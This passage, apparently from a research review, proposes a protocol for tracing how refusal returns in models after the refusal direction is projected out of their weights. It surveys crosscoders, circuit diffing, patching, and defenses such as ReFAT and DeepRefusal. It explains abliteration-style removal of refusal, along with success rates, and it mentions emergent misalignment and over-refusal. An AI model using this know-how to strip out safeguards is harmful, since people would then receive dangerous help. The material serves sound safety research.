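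The second problem is latent decoupling. The crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one feature for both models, or with two features that always activate together, one for each model. The L1 penalty is the same either way, so training doesn't favour the single feature, which is the correct description.

Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed number of active features, averaged over a batch. Small decoder vectors are then not penalised, while two features for one concept count twice towards the fixed number. They also introduced a check called latent scaling, which measures how well a supposedly new feature's direction explains the earlier model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder assigned only to the chat model failed this check, whereas most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The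 BatchTopK features included several for refusal, such as one for requests for harmful instructions and another for stereotypes.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues inserted them into the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Inserting all the features closed 78% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens measured, but only 59% over whole answers. Inserting what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the whole-answer gap than the features did. A crosscoder might therefore represent the start of a refusal reasonably well but miss much of what happens later.

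For a steered model, the natural design is a crosscoder over three models: the original, the steered one and the recovered one. Lindsey and colleagues note that the method isn't limited to two, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) tracks features across successive training stages in this way, though it warns against treating them as ground truth. The lengths of a refusal feature's decoder vectors would suggest these readings:

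| Original | Steered | Recovered | Simplest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Short | Long | Fine-tuning revived an old feature |
| Short | Short | Long | Fine-tuning created a feature, or an old one now responds to new inputs |
| Long | Long | Long, in a new direction | The model uses an old concept differently |

Shrinkage would be particularly likely with an L1 crosscoder, because the weakened refusal signal in the edited Qwen3-14B and SOLAR would resemble the 0.15 in the example. The crosscoder might reduce that signal to zero, and a feature that fine-tuning had only strengthened would then look rebuilt. BatchTopK should largely prevent this, but it can't resolve the ambiguity in the second row. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates on different inputs, and much of the study of recovery depends on that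 distinction.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) partly answer this in *Delta-Crosscoder* by adding a feature's decoder vector to the model from before fine-tuning and checking whether the behaviour appears. If adding the recovered model's refusal feature made a steered model refuse, the steered model's later layers could already use that signal, and fine-tuning would only have needed to supply it. Kassem and colleagues also found that ordinary crosscoders, even with BatchTopK, tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning, because rare changes contribute little to the reconstruction loss. Their version adds a loss for the difference between the two models' activations.

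The features should also recur when researchers train the dictionary again from a different random start. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that an average of 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 had no match in a second run. The cause was a few huge activations that each run split up differently. When they removed the direction that dominates these activations and then trained the autoencoders, between 73% and 99.5% of the top features matched in the affected models. They studied autoencoders, but researchers should make the same check before identifying one crosscoder feature as the carrier of recovered refusal.

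### Circuit-Diff and the changing dictionary

Neither adapters nor crosscoders directly show how a whole pathway has changed. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) compared a model's attribution graphs before and after a weight edit, using one cross-layer transcoder for both. They made small edits to single facts in Gemma-2-2B, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and looked for features that appeared in or disappeared from the graph.

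The difficulty is that the transcoder learned to imitate the unedited model. A difference between the graphs could come from the edit or from the transcoder fitting the edited model badly. Friedman and Song therefore trained a second transcoder, starting from the first, on the edited model's activations and built four graphs:

| | Original transcoder | Retrained transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | A | D |
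| Edited model | B | C |

Comparing A with B shows the effect of the edit when the transcoder stays the same. Comparing B with C shows the effect of retraining the transcoder, and comparing A with D shows how that retraining changes the unedited model's graph.

This control was less informative than it might have been. After a single edit, the original transcoder still performed so well on general text that retraining stopped after 100 steps, and D was almost identical to A. With 50 or more edits, retraining altered the transcoder so much that the unedited model's graph changed too. Friedman and Song kept the original transcoder for their main results. Its replacement score is roughly the share of influence that runs through features instead of error nodes. This score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on prompts about other facts, so the poor fit was confined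 to the edited fact.

A second control filters out background changes in activation. Across 500 edits, 96.2% of the features in the edited model's graph had become more active, too many to be informative. Friedman and Song measured how much activations changed on prompts about related but unedited facts, and kept only features whose change was larger than 99% of those changes. This reduced the share of features counted as more active to 14.0%. The share counted as less active fell from 48.2% to 3.2%.

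The selected features were tested by activating the top 5% in the unedited model. Without the filter, this raised the new answer by 9.98 logits relative to the average logit, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen for their overall influence in the graph. With the filter, the figures were 8.16 and 4.94. Circuit-Diff was no better than the influence ranking at suppressing the old answer (−42.4 against −41.3), and with the filter it was worse (−24.8 against −35.3). These tests covered 24 edits and used the best patching strength for each set of features, so they overstate how well both methods perform. Circuit-Diff seems better at finding what an edit has added than what it has displaced, which is encouraging for a study of recovery, where the main question is what fine-tuning has added.

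After a steering edit, the original transcoder's decoder vectors would still write along the refusal direction d, as the original MLPs did, but the steered model's MLPs would not. The error nodes would have to cancel the transcoder's output along d, and the graph would show refusal features sending a signal that never reaches the residual stream. A possible fix, which nobody seems to have tested, is to apply the projection that edits the weights to the decoder as well, W_dec′ = W_dec − ddᵀW_dec, and to the decoder's biases. This removes the transcoder's output along d without retraining. The fit could still be poor because the steered model's MLPs also receive different inputs, and fine-tuning every weight would probably make it worse.

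If the filter used harmless requests as its baseline, it could discard the features that restored refusal. Fine-tuning might have restored refusal through a constant shift on every prompt, in which case those features would change just as much on harmless requests. An unedited model given the same fine-tuning would be a safer comparison.

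## How to trace the recovered pathway

No published study seems to have followed a circuit from a steered model through later fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues leave this analysis to future work, along with the simpler test of steering the recovered model again. The protocol here is therefore a proposal that combines published methods, most of which researchers have tried only on unsteered models. Its predictions are inferences.

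The closest existing study is *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026), which examines what a model does when a passage in its prompt contradicts a fact it has memorised. Gupta and Gupta estimated a direction for following the passage, then trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B in nine ways. They identified the eight most influential attention heads in the starting model and in six of the trained ones. Each trained model shared at least seven of these heads with the starting model, while a matched fact-recall task shared none. Subtracting the direction estimated before training also suppressed the improvement in the two kinds of trained model they tested.

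Nobody had removed the direction from these models before training, so the behaviour could improve without another route. This kind of test can also mislead. In one case, supervised training on contradictory passages improved the model by about 6 percentage points. Subtracting the direction afterwards lowered a closely related score by 40 points more than subtracting a random direction did. The direction evidently controls the behaviour as a whole, but that doesn't establish that the 6-point gain came through it.

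### Five models

Comparing only the original model with the recovered one would mix up the effects of the edit, self-repair and ordinary training. Separating them takes five models:

1. The original model.
2. The steered model, which is the original with the refusal direction d projected out of its weights.
3. The recovered model, which is the steered model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
4. The trained control, which is the original model after the same SFT.
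5. The filtered control, which is the steered model after SFT on the same data without the refusals. An ordinary answer replaces each refusal, so the amount of training stays the same.

The trained control shows which changes SFT makes in any model. If c is a component's contribution to refusal, the change specific to the edited model is

(c_recovered − c_steered) − (c_trained − c_original)

These contributions should be in logits, because most of the original models' refusal rates are already near 100%.

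The filtered control tests whether the refusals in the data matter. Gupta and Gupta used a similar control, SFT without contradictory passages. Over four runs, the model trained on contradictions scored 6.3 points above the starting model but only 4.4 above this control, so almost a third of the gain came from something other than the contradictions. If the filtered control also starts refusing, it is a second recovered model to trace, in which refusal returned after training on ordinary answers alone.

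Each trained model needs several runs with different random seeds. Llama-3.2-3B would be a sensible model to start with because the edit removed the direction completely, SFT brought back much of the model's refusal, and Cheng and colleagues have already mapped how refusal steering passes through it.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Refusal could return in at least four ways:

- **Same signal:** new weights write along d again, and the old circuit responds to it.
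- **New entrance:** the model still writes almost nothing along d, but another direction now feeds the components that used to respond to d.
- **Side route:** a minor route to refusal, which the edit left in place, becomes strong enough to produce refusals.
- **New route:** components that previously had no part in refusal now produce it.

| Test | Same signal | New entrance | Side route | New route |
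|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation along d | Rises towards the original level | Stays near the steered level | Stays near the steered level | Stays near the steered level |
| Projecting out d again | Refusal falls sharply | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Re-estimated refusal direction | Close to d | Differs from d; adding it makes the steered model refuse | Differs from d; already has a weak effect in the steered model | Differs from d; adding it does little in the steered model |
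| Patching from the recovered model into the steered one | The part along d restores refusal | A part perpendicular to d restores refusal through the old later components | Outputs of the minor route restore refusal | Early patches fail; patches close to the output work |
| Circuit overlap with the original model and trained control | High throughout | High in later layers, lower where the signal enters | High only if their circuits include weak edges | Low throughout |

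The first two tests can only separate "same signal" from the other possibilities, but they take the least compute. They can also reveal a variant that matters for Qwen3-14B and SOLAR, where the edit was partial. If the activation along d stays low but projecting d out stops refusal, later components have probably become more sensitive to what remained of the signal.

"Side route" and "new route" differ in degree, since almost any new route will use some existing parts. Researchers could set the boundary between them before fine-tuning by searching the steered model for weak and dormant refusal components, using the double ablation that Gong and colleagues applied to backup heads. Mixtures of routes are also likely, and refusal might recover in different ways for different kinds of request.

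### Measuring the old signal and removing it again

The first step is to record the activation along d at every layer and token for harmful and harmless requests in all five models. A signal that separates the two kinds of request will increase the difference between their activations, while a constant push towards refusal will raise both. In a fully ablated model, researchers can also trace any new signal to its source by computing dᵀWz for each component.

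Next, they project d out of the recovered model and measure refusal. Using projection rather than subtracting a fixed multiple of d, as Gupta and Gupta did with their direction, is important here. If the refusal signal now arises through a new route, the old later components may still respond to d. Subtracting a large multiple of d could then stop refusal even though d carried none of the recovered signal. In a fully ablated Llama model, projection removes only what fine-tuning has added along d.

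In the partly edited models, projection would also remove the signal that the edit had left. A cleaner test there is to undo only the part of the update that lies along d:

W_test = W_ft − ddᵀ(W_ft − W_steer)

The reverse test adds only ddᵀ(W_ft − W_steer) to the steered model's weights. If refusal returns, the tiny new rows are sufficient to restore it. Neither test requires a circuit search, and together they would resolve much of the uncertainty about Glass and colleagues' result.

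Both tests need random directions for comparison, and steering at a single layer can miss an effect. In Gupta and Gupta's experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, subtracting the direction lowered the score by about 20 points at layer 15 but by a statistically insignificant 2 points at layer 21. Anyone who had tried only layer 21 might have concluded that the direction no longer affected the score.

The third measurement re-estimates the refusal direction in each model. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this at successive training stages and reports the direction's length, its cosine with the original direction, and

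ΔRefusal = 1 − (refusal rate with the new direction removed) / (refusal rate before removal)

If a model refuses 60% of requests normally and 15% after the removal, ΔRefusal is 0.75. The length and cosine are not enough on their own, because harmful and harmless requests differ in content, so a difference of means will produce some direction even in a model that refuses neither.

That study keeps the token position fixed across stages, which may not be safe. Chhabra and colleagues, who studied the Llama model fine-tuned on medical data, found that fine-tuning can shift both the layer and the token where the search finds the direction. The search should therefore cover all layers again. However, the old direction may still work at the new layer. When the researchers built it into the weights there, the success rate of one jailbreak attack fell from 31% to 4%.

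### An invented example

Suppose two steered models, A and B, recover to the same refusal rate. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Measurement | Original | Steered | Recovered A | Recovered B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 95% | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| Signal along d, harmful minus harmless | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Refusal after projecting out d | 5% | 5% | 7% | 58% |
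| Refusal after projecting out a random direction | 95% | 5% | 60% | 59% |
| Cosine of re-estimated direction with d | 1 | – | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Steered model's refusal with the part along d patched in | – | – | 50% | 6% |
| Steered model's refusal with the part along the re-estimated direction patched in | – | – | 52% | 48% |
| Overlap of later-layer edges with the original | – | – | 0.71 | 0.69 |

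In A, the signal along d has partly returned, and removing it stops almost all refusals. Adding this signal to the steered model restores most refusals. A has therefore recovered refusal through the same signal.

B refuses just as often even though its activations have almost no component along d, and projecting d out has little effect. Adding B's new direction to the steered model, which has had no fine-tuning, makes that model start refusing. Its later layers could therefore already respond to the direction, which suggests that fine-tuning found a new way to activate an existing pathway rather than building a new one. To check whether the steered model was already using the new direction to carry some of the refusal signal, one would remove the direction from that model. If this lowered the logit for refusing by only 0.1, compared with 4 in B, the direction carried very little of the signal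 before fine-tuning.

Edge overlap is almost the same for A and B, so a study that relied on it would have missed the difference between them. Real results would probably be less clear. If projecting out d lowered refusal from 60% to 35%, some of the refusals would depend on d and some would not. The shares that depend on each signal need not add up to the total, because either signal alone might be enough for some requests.

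### Finding circuits when there are many

The next step is to search for a refusal circuit in every model, using matched harmful and harmless requests. The analysis could most easily go wrong at this step, because a behaviour rarely has a single correct circuit.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits inside it reproduced its answers perfectly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that large models can also have several faithful circuits with little overlap. There are so many possible subsets of edges that some produce nearly identical outputs, and a small difference in output doesn't change the model's decision if that decision has some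 margin.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. A partly recovered model that refuses half of all harmful requests may well have low confidence on many of them, so its circuits could be harder to identify than the original model's.

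*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of the problem and a remedy. It uses an OR gate in which nodes A and B both copy the same input. A circuit with only A always gives the right output, and so does one with only B. These two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest doesn't decide between them, but intervening on single nodes shows which circuit matches the full network. Switching A off in the full network changes nothing because B still works, but in the circuit with only A it switches the output off. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network under all such interventions.

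Researchers can test a recovered model by disabling the old refusal circuit alone, the suspected new one alone, and then both. If the model still refuses when either is disabled but not when both are, each circuit is sufficient for refusal without the other, and it would be wrong to call one of them the recovery circuit.

The search settings can affect which circuit is found even more than the model does. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the circuit that names a gift's recipient in GPT-2 small, using 15,840 combinations of published settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges. The most common conclusion, from 41% of the usable settings, was that the behaviour is mainly in early layers, while the next most common, from 28%, was that it is in late layers.

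Some of this disagreement arises only because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. But when Mahale compared circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed on which part of the model mattered most. The choice of measure, such as logit difference, affected the full conclusions more than any other setting.

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs while keeping the method fixed, and found circuits that looked different but worked on one another's inputs. This is more reassuring than Mahale's result, where changing the method produced circuits that also behaved differently. A study of recovery should therefore use identical settings for all five models and repeat the comparison with a second set.

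A study should also repeat each search on fresh samples of prompts and keep the edges that appear in most runs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend. The repeats show how much the results vary when the model hasn't changed. If two searches of the original model share 40% of their edges, a 35% overlap between the original and recovered models is weak evidence of rewiring. In a related check, Wang, Hu and colleagues altered between 10% and 90% of the dataset and measured how many edges stayed in the circuit. They also tested a randomly initialised model and found its circuits much less stable.

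### Choosing the baseline

Faithfulness scores also depend on the baseline used for everything outside the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller and colleagues retested the best-known circuit for naming a gift's recipient. Its discoverers had reported a faithfulness of 87%, but other reasonable procedures gave scores above 100% or below 0%. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that the choice of measure and corruption method could change the results.

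Miller and colleagues explain one cause with a tiny compiled transformer that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Setting that edge to zero breaks the model, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so the edge seems essential or irrelevant depending on the replacement value, or baseline. They conclude that the baseline partly defines the task.

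Recovered refusal could have the same problem. A baseline from harmless requests would contain any constant push towards refusal, so a circuit search would miss it. A baseline from the steered model on the same harmful request would reveal that push, but it would also pick up every unrelated effect of fine-tuning, so researchers need both baselines.

The steered model hardly refuses, so the denominator of its faithfulness score may be close to zero, which makes the score very large or meaningless. Raw changes in logits are safer for this model, and results for individual requests should accompany the averages.

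### Patching from one model into another

Once the searches have produced candidate components, researchers can test them by cross-model patching from the recovered model into the steered one. They should start with the components that wrote along d in the original model, then test those that responded to d.

To find out where fine-tuning created the signal, researchers can copy weights as well as activations. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, did this in a study of instruction-following, moving the weights of single heads and neurons from a fine-tuned model into its base model. For recovery, the score of a component c would be

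E(c) = (F(steered, with c's weights from recovered) − F(steered)) / (F(recovered) − F(steered))

where F is a measure of refusal. A low score despite a successful activation patch would point to a change in earlier layers. In Sun and colleagues' study, early components seemed to be the source of the instruction signal, middle-layer heads gathered and routed it, and later components turned it into text.

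Activation patching also overwrites whatever earlier layers have put into the patched activation. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* by switching between two models' weights from token to token. They fine-tuned four models on facts about invented films, such as which actors had appeared together. Using the fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt nearly reproduced the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while using them on all the other tokens reproduced almost none of it.

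The second test is worth copying because it checks whether the selected parts are necessary. In a refusal study, one could apply the recovered weights separately to the words that describe the harmful act, the last tokens of the prompt, and everything else. If only the last tokens matter, the model probably already represented the harm before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changed how it used that information.

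Patching a single direction is more precise, but it fails if the researcher has chosen the wrong one. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), patching the plane where the researchers expected an improvement to lie raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching the 16 directions in which the base and fine-tuned models' activations differed most recovered 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. If patching along d fails, choosing directions by the difference in activations could find a small set that does carry refusal.

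A failed patch at one layer of the final prompt token does not rule out a signal that is at another position, is spread over several activations, or forms later in the network (*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, 2026).

### When a patch works for the wrong reason

Activations from another model may be unlike anything the receiving model normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this happens even when the activations come from the same model. For example, if all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the origin.

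Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate a pathway that the model never normally uses, and so produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the experiment is meant to show. For example, patching the original model's signal along d into a fully ablated model inserts a signal that the ablated model cannot produce itself. If the ablated model then refuses, this is good evidence that its later layers can still respond to d, but no evidence that it uses d without the patch.

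One safeguard is to flag patched activations that lie far from the usual ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It flags distances above 2 by default. Researchers would have to calibrate that threshold, because activations can have thousands of dimensions, and even an ordinary one typically has a distance of about the square root of the number of dimensions.

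Distance is a poor guide anyway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate under an intervention, so Liu and Chen knew exactly which successes depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures were worse than chance at identifying those successes, with AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46.

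Their alternative keeps later neurons within the range seen in ordinary runs with the same output, then checks how much of the decision disappears. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range (AUC 0.82 to 1.00). It was unreliable in the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual (0.39 to 0.70). The range would also be hard to measure in a steered model, which refuses so rarely that there are few ordinary refusals to use.

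Liu and Chen found that interventions optimised to produce a particular answer were especially likely to use the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one optimised method on one task. Plain patches are therefore preferable to learned ones.

The filtered control offers another check if it still complies with harmful requests. Its activations also come from a different, fine-tuned model, but they should not carry recovered refusal. If patching them into the steered model also causes refusals, the patches are probably just disrupting it.

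### Measuring whole answers

First-token scores can miss a switch between refusal and compliance later in the answer, so researchers could apply Cheng and colleagues' token-by-token patching to fixed answers. They would give all five models the same refusal and the same compliant answer to each request, because differences in the text would also change the activations. They should then let the models write freely, with the chosen intervention active throughout, and judge the complete answers.

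For open-ended text, Sun and colleagues estimate a direction for following instructions and score an intervention by how closely it aligns the model's internal state with that direction. This score is less sensitive to wording than the logit of one token. In a study of recovery, however, using d as the direction would assume that refusal returns through d, and a model that refused through another direction would score badly. It would be safer to use a late-layer direction estimated separately in the recovered model and tested by ablation.

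### From components to features, and from the end to the beginning

Feature-level comparison, for example with a transcoder adapter, should come after patching, because patching can narrow the comparison to a few layers. If patching shows that no layer carries much of the recovered signal, the change may be too spread out for a short list of features to explain.

The last step is to repeat the main measurements on checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. The order of events can help separate causes from by-products. If the signal along d rises only after refusal has returned, it can't have caused the early recovery. The pathway might also change during fine-tuning, with refusal first returning through the old signal and later depending on something else.

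The early checkpoints matter most. Gupta and Gupta tracked their direction through 800 steps of preference training and found that its cosine with the original never fell below 0.968. But the model had made about 90% of its gain by step 160, the first checkpoint they report, so they could not see what happened during most of the change. For a run of 1,024 steps, like Glass and colleagues' SFT, saving the model at steps 4, 8, 16 and so on would take only nine checkpoints and cover the start in detail.

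The speed of recovery is also informative. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studied speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another. They relearned the lost language faster than control models did, and this advantage shrank most when the researchers replaced the earliest layers. A similar test for refusal would need a sixth model, one that had never learned to refuse. If the steered model reached a 50% refusal rate in fewer steps than the sixth model, researchers could replace groups of the steered model's layers with the sixth model's and see which replacements removed the advantage.

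## Training a model while the steering is switched on

Glass and colleagues' models regained refusal by accident, from a few hundred refusals in otherwise ordinary data. Other researchers deliberately induce this kind of compensation by steering a model during fine-tuning and then switching the steering off. Some remove the refusal direction so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. Others remove or add an unwanted trait so that the model does not learn it from the training data. These experiments show what training can do while a direction is blocked or boosted, but it is less clear from them whether training builds anything new.

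### Refusing without the refusal direction

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) began as a defence against jailbreaks. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found that four kinds of jailbreak shift a model's activations roughly opposite to its refusal direction. When they reset the direction to its usual value for harmful requests, attacks that had worked mostly failed. Removing the direction is therefore a cheap imitation of an attack, and ReFAT trains the model to refuse in spite of it:

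loss = −p log π(y | x, d removed) − (1 − p) log π(y | x) − log π(y′ | x′)

Here x is a harmful request and y is a refusal, while x′ is a harmless request and y′ is a helpful answer. Yu and colleagues set p to 0.5, so about half of the training on refusals took place without d. They recomputed d every four steps because fine-tuning can change it. They removed d only during training, in roughly the last three quarters of the layers.

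To test the result, they removed the direction again and counted how many harmful requests the models answered:

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The models in the middle column are the useful control, because they were trained on the same refusals with the direction left in place. In Llama, refusal training alone made almost no difference.

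In the published examples, Llama trained with ReFAT still opens in a chatty, cooperative tone when the direction is removed, as the original model does, but then declines. The old direction may still control the opening while something else produces the refusal, but a handful of examples can't establish this.

DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, introduced, removes the direction at random places instead. It uses one direction, computed before training:

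h′ = h − QM d(dᵀh)

Q is a random switch for the layer, and M is a random switch for the token. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The method removes d where both are 1, which is a share p² of the activations, or a quarter at p = 0.5. The method also trains the model to refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

Xie and colleagues varied p in Llama-3-8B. The table's two middle columns give the share of harmful requests the model answered when they removed either the original direction or one recomputed from the trained model. The last column gives the share of harmless requests it refused, on 200 prompts from two over-refusal test sets.

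| p | Original direction removed | Recomputed direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The p = 0.3 model is the most interesting for studying recovery. It hardly relied on the original direction to refuse, but removing a recomputed direction still stopped most of its refusals. Training had apparently moved refusal to another single direction rather than spreading it across several. At p = 0.5, removing the recomputed direction no longer had this effect. Xie and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so the exact value of p at which the change occurs is uncertain.

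Over-refusal rises with p, perhaps because the original refusal signal returns when the steering is switched off. Suppose a model refuses when support for refusal exceeds 3 logits. The old direction contributes 5 on a harmful request and 2 on a harmless one that sounds dangerous, so the model refuses only the first. When trained without that direction, the model learns another route that contributes 4 and 1.5, which again separates the two requests. With the direction restored, the totals are 9 and 3.5, and the model refuses both. There is little sign of this in ReFAT at p = 0.5. Llama complied with 97.6% of harmless prompts that look risky after the training, compared with 97.2% before, though Yu and colleagues used a different mix of test prompts.

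### Refusals that explain themselves

Changing the wording of refusals can have a similar effect without any steering during training. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusals depend on one direction because they are short and formulaic. They fine-tuned three chat models on 5,711 ordinary instructions and 4,289 harmful prompts. Each harmful prompt was paired with a longer answer containing a neutral overview of the topic, a refusal, and the reason for refusing.

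They then recomputed the refusal direction in each trained model and projected it out of the weights. The trained models still refused 90.9% to 96.7% of harmful requests, whereas the original models refused 13.6% to 20.7% after the same treatment. However, the projection did more damage to the models' other abilities. Llama-2-7B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and about a tenth of its answers became incoherent. Qwen2.5-3B lost almost nothing.

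Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that the longer answers spread the refusal signal over many dimensions. They measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Removing the direction shrank this distance by 38% in the original Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 13% in the retrained one, so the direction accounts for less of the difference after retraining. The remaining difference may not be related to refusal, since the prompts also differ in topic.

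Timing is another possible explanation. When a model begins with a neutral overview, whether it will refuse doesn't have to be determined by the end of the prompt. If this is determined several sentences later, a direction computed from the prompt could miss it. The judge also classified answers only as safe or unsafe, so a harmless overview without a refusal might count as a success. The main comparison is with the original models, not with models fine-tuned on short refusals to the same prompts, so some of the benefit may come from the extra refusal training.

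*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) independently supports the general idea. In OLMo-2 1B, repetitive refusal openings concentrated the training gradients and refusal features in a few dimensions, while more varied openings spread them out and made refusal harder to remove. If this holds in larger models, the variety of refusals in the fine-tuning data could affect which route recovery takes. OpenOrca's refusals presumably repeat a few stock phrases, which would favour a new but still concentrated direction.

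### Evidence for a new mechanism

If a model still refuses after its original refusal direction is removed, training may only have moved that direction. Xie and colleagues found this in Llama-2-7B after ordinary refusal training. Removing the original direction made the model answer 90.4% of harmful requests before training and 20.7% afterwards, but removing a recomputed direction from the retrained model raised the figure to 73.3%. DeepRefusal reduced the two post-training figures to 0.0% and 36.9%, so recomputing the direction still restored much of the vulnerability.

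Recomputing the direction is a better test, but the result depends on who trains the model and how they search for the direction. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested DeepRefusal themselves. Their Llama-3-8B answered 16.0% of harmful requests after they removed its difference-of-means direction, and 37.5% after they removed a direction found by optimisation. Xie and colleagues had reported 0.2% for the difference-of-means test in their main results. For Llama-2-7B, Coalson and Hong measured 1.0%, which is lower than Xie and colleagues' figure.

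ReFAT's results deserve even more caution. Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparison because they couldn't reliably reproduce its reported results and found no official code. Xie and colleagues tried a version of DeepRefusal that, like ReFAT, recomputes the direction during training. They found the changing direction unstable, and removing a recomputed direction from that model made it answer 75.8% of harmful requests.

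A model that withstands every recomputed direction may not have developed that resistance in response to steering. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that no single direction removes refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing. Removing the direction found at the end of the prompt reversed 4% of its refusals. Another direction stopped 88% of them, but only by making the answers incoherent. Steered training therefore also needs a control model trained on the same data without steering.

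Disturbing a model's activations during training can also concentrate refusal in fewer dimensions instead of spreading it. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied Llama-2-7B after training with adversarial perturbations in its fourth layer. Two dimensions then accounted for about 74% of the variation in the activation differences between harmful and harmless prompts, up from 54% in the original model. With its own refusal direction removed, the trained model refused 16.9% of harmful requests. The original refused 20.4% under the same treatment, which is about the same given the sampling error. The perturbations did not target the refusal direction, which may be why they did not move refusal to other directions.

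Coalson and Hong come closest to testing directly for new mechanisms. They find a refusal direction, remove it, and train the model to refuse without it. They repeat this for ten rounds, each time removing all the directions found so far. In Llama-3-8B, five of the directions cut compliance with harmless prompts below 80% when added one at a time, and three cut it below 10%. When they removed all ten together, the model answered only 1% of harmful requests.

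A comparison version removed only the latest direction in each round. The model trained this way also learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but removing all ten made it answer 97% of harmful requests. So a new refusal direction found in a recovered model may not be an independent backup, even if adding it causes refusal.

The 1% is less impressive than it looks, because the last round of training already takes place with all ten directions removed. Removing a newly optimised direction is a harder test, and it made the trained Llama answer 17.0% of harmful requests. Directions six to ten were also nearly inactive on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that refusal may by then depend on nonlinear processes that a search for directions cannot find, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully explain how the trained models refuse. The experiments show that training can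 make refusal largely independent of the original direction, but they do not identify which components then produce it.

### Keeping a concept out of what the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes a direction for the opposite purpose. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of computer code with security flaws. Models fine-tuned on it learn to write insecure code, but some also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. CAFT is meant to let a model learn to write the insecure code without becoming misaligned in this way.

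The researchers first look for directions that represent unwanted concepts. One method is to fine-tune normally, find the main directions in which the activations changed, and read the texts that score highest or lowest on each. Some of these directions responded to text about violence, crime or secrets. The researchers then repeat the fine-tuning with the unwanted directions projected out:

h′ = h − VVᵀh

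The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. After training, the model runs without the projection.

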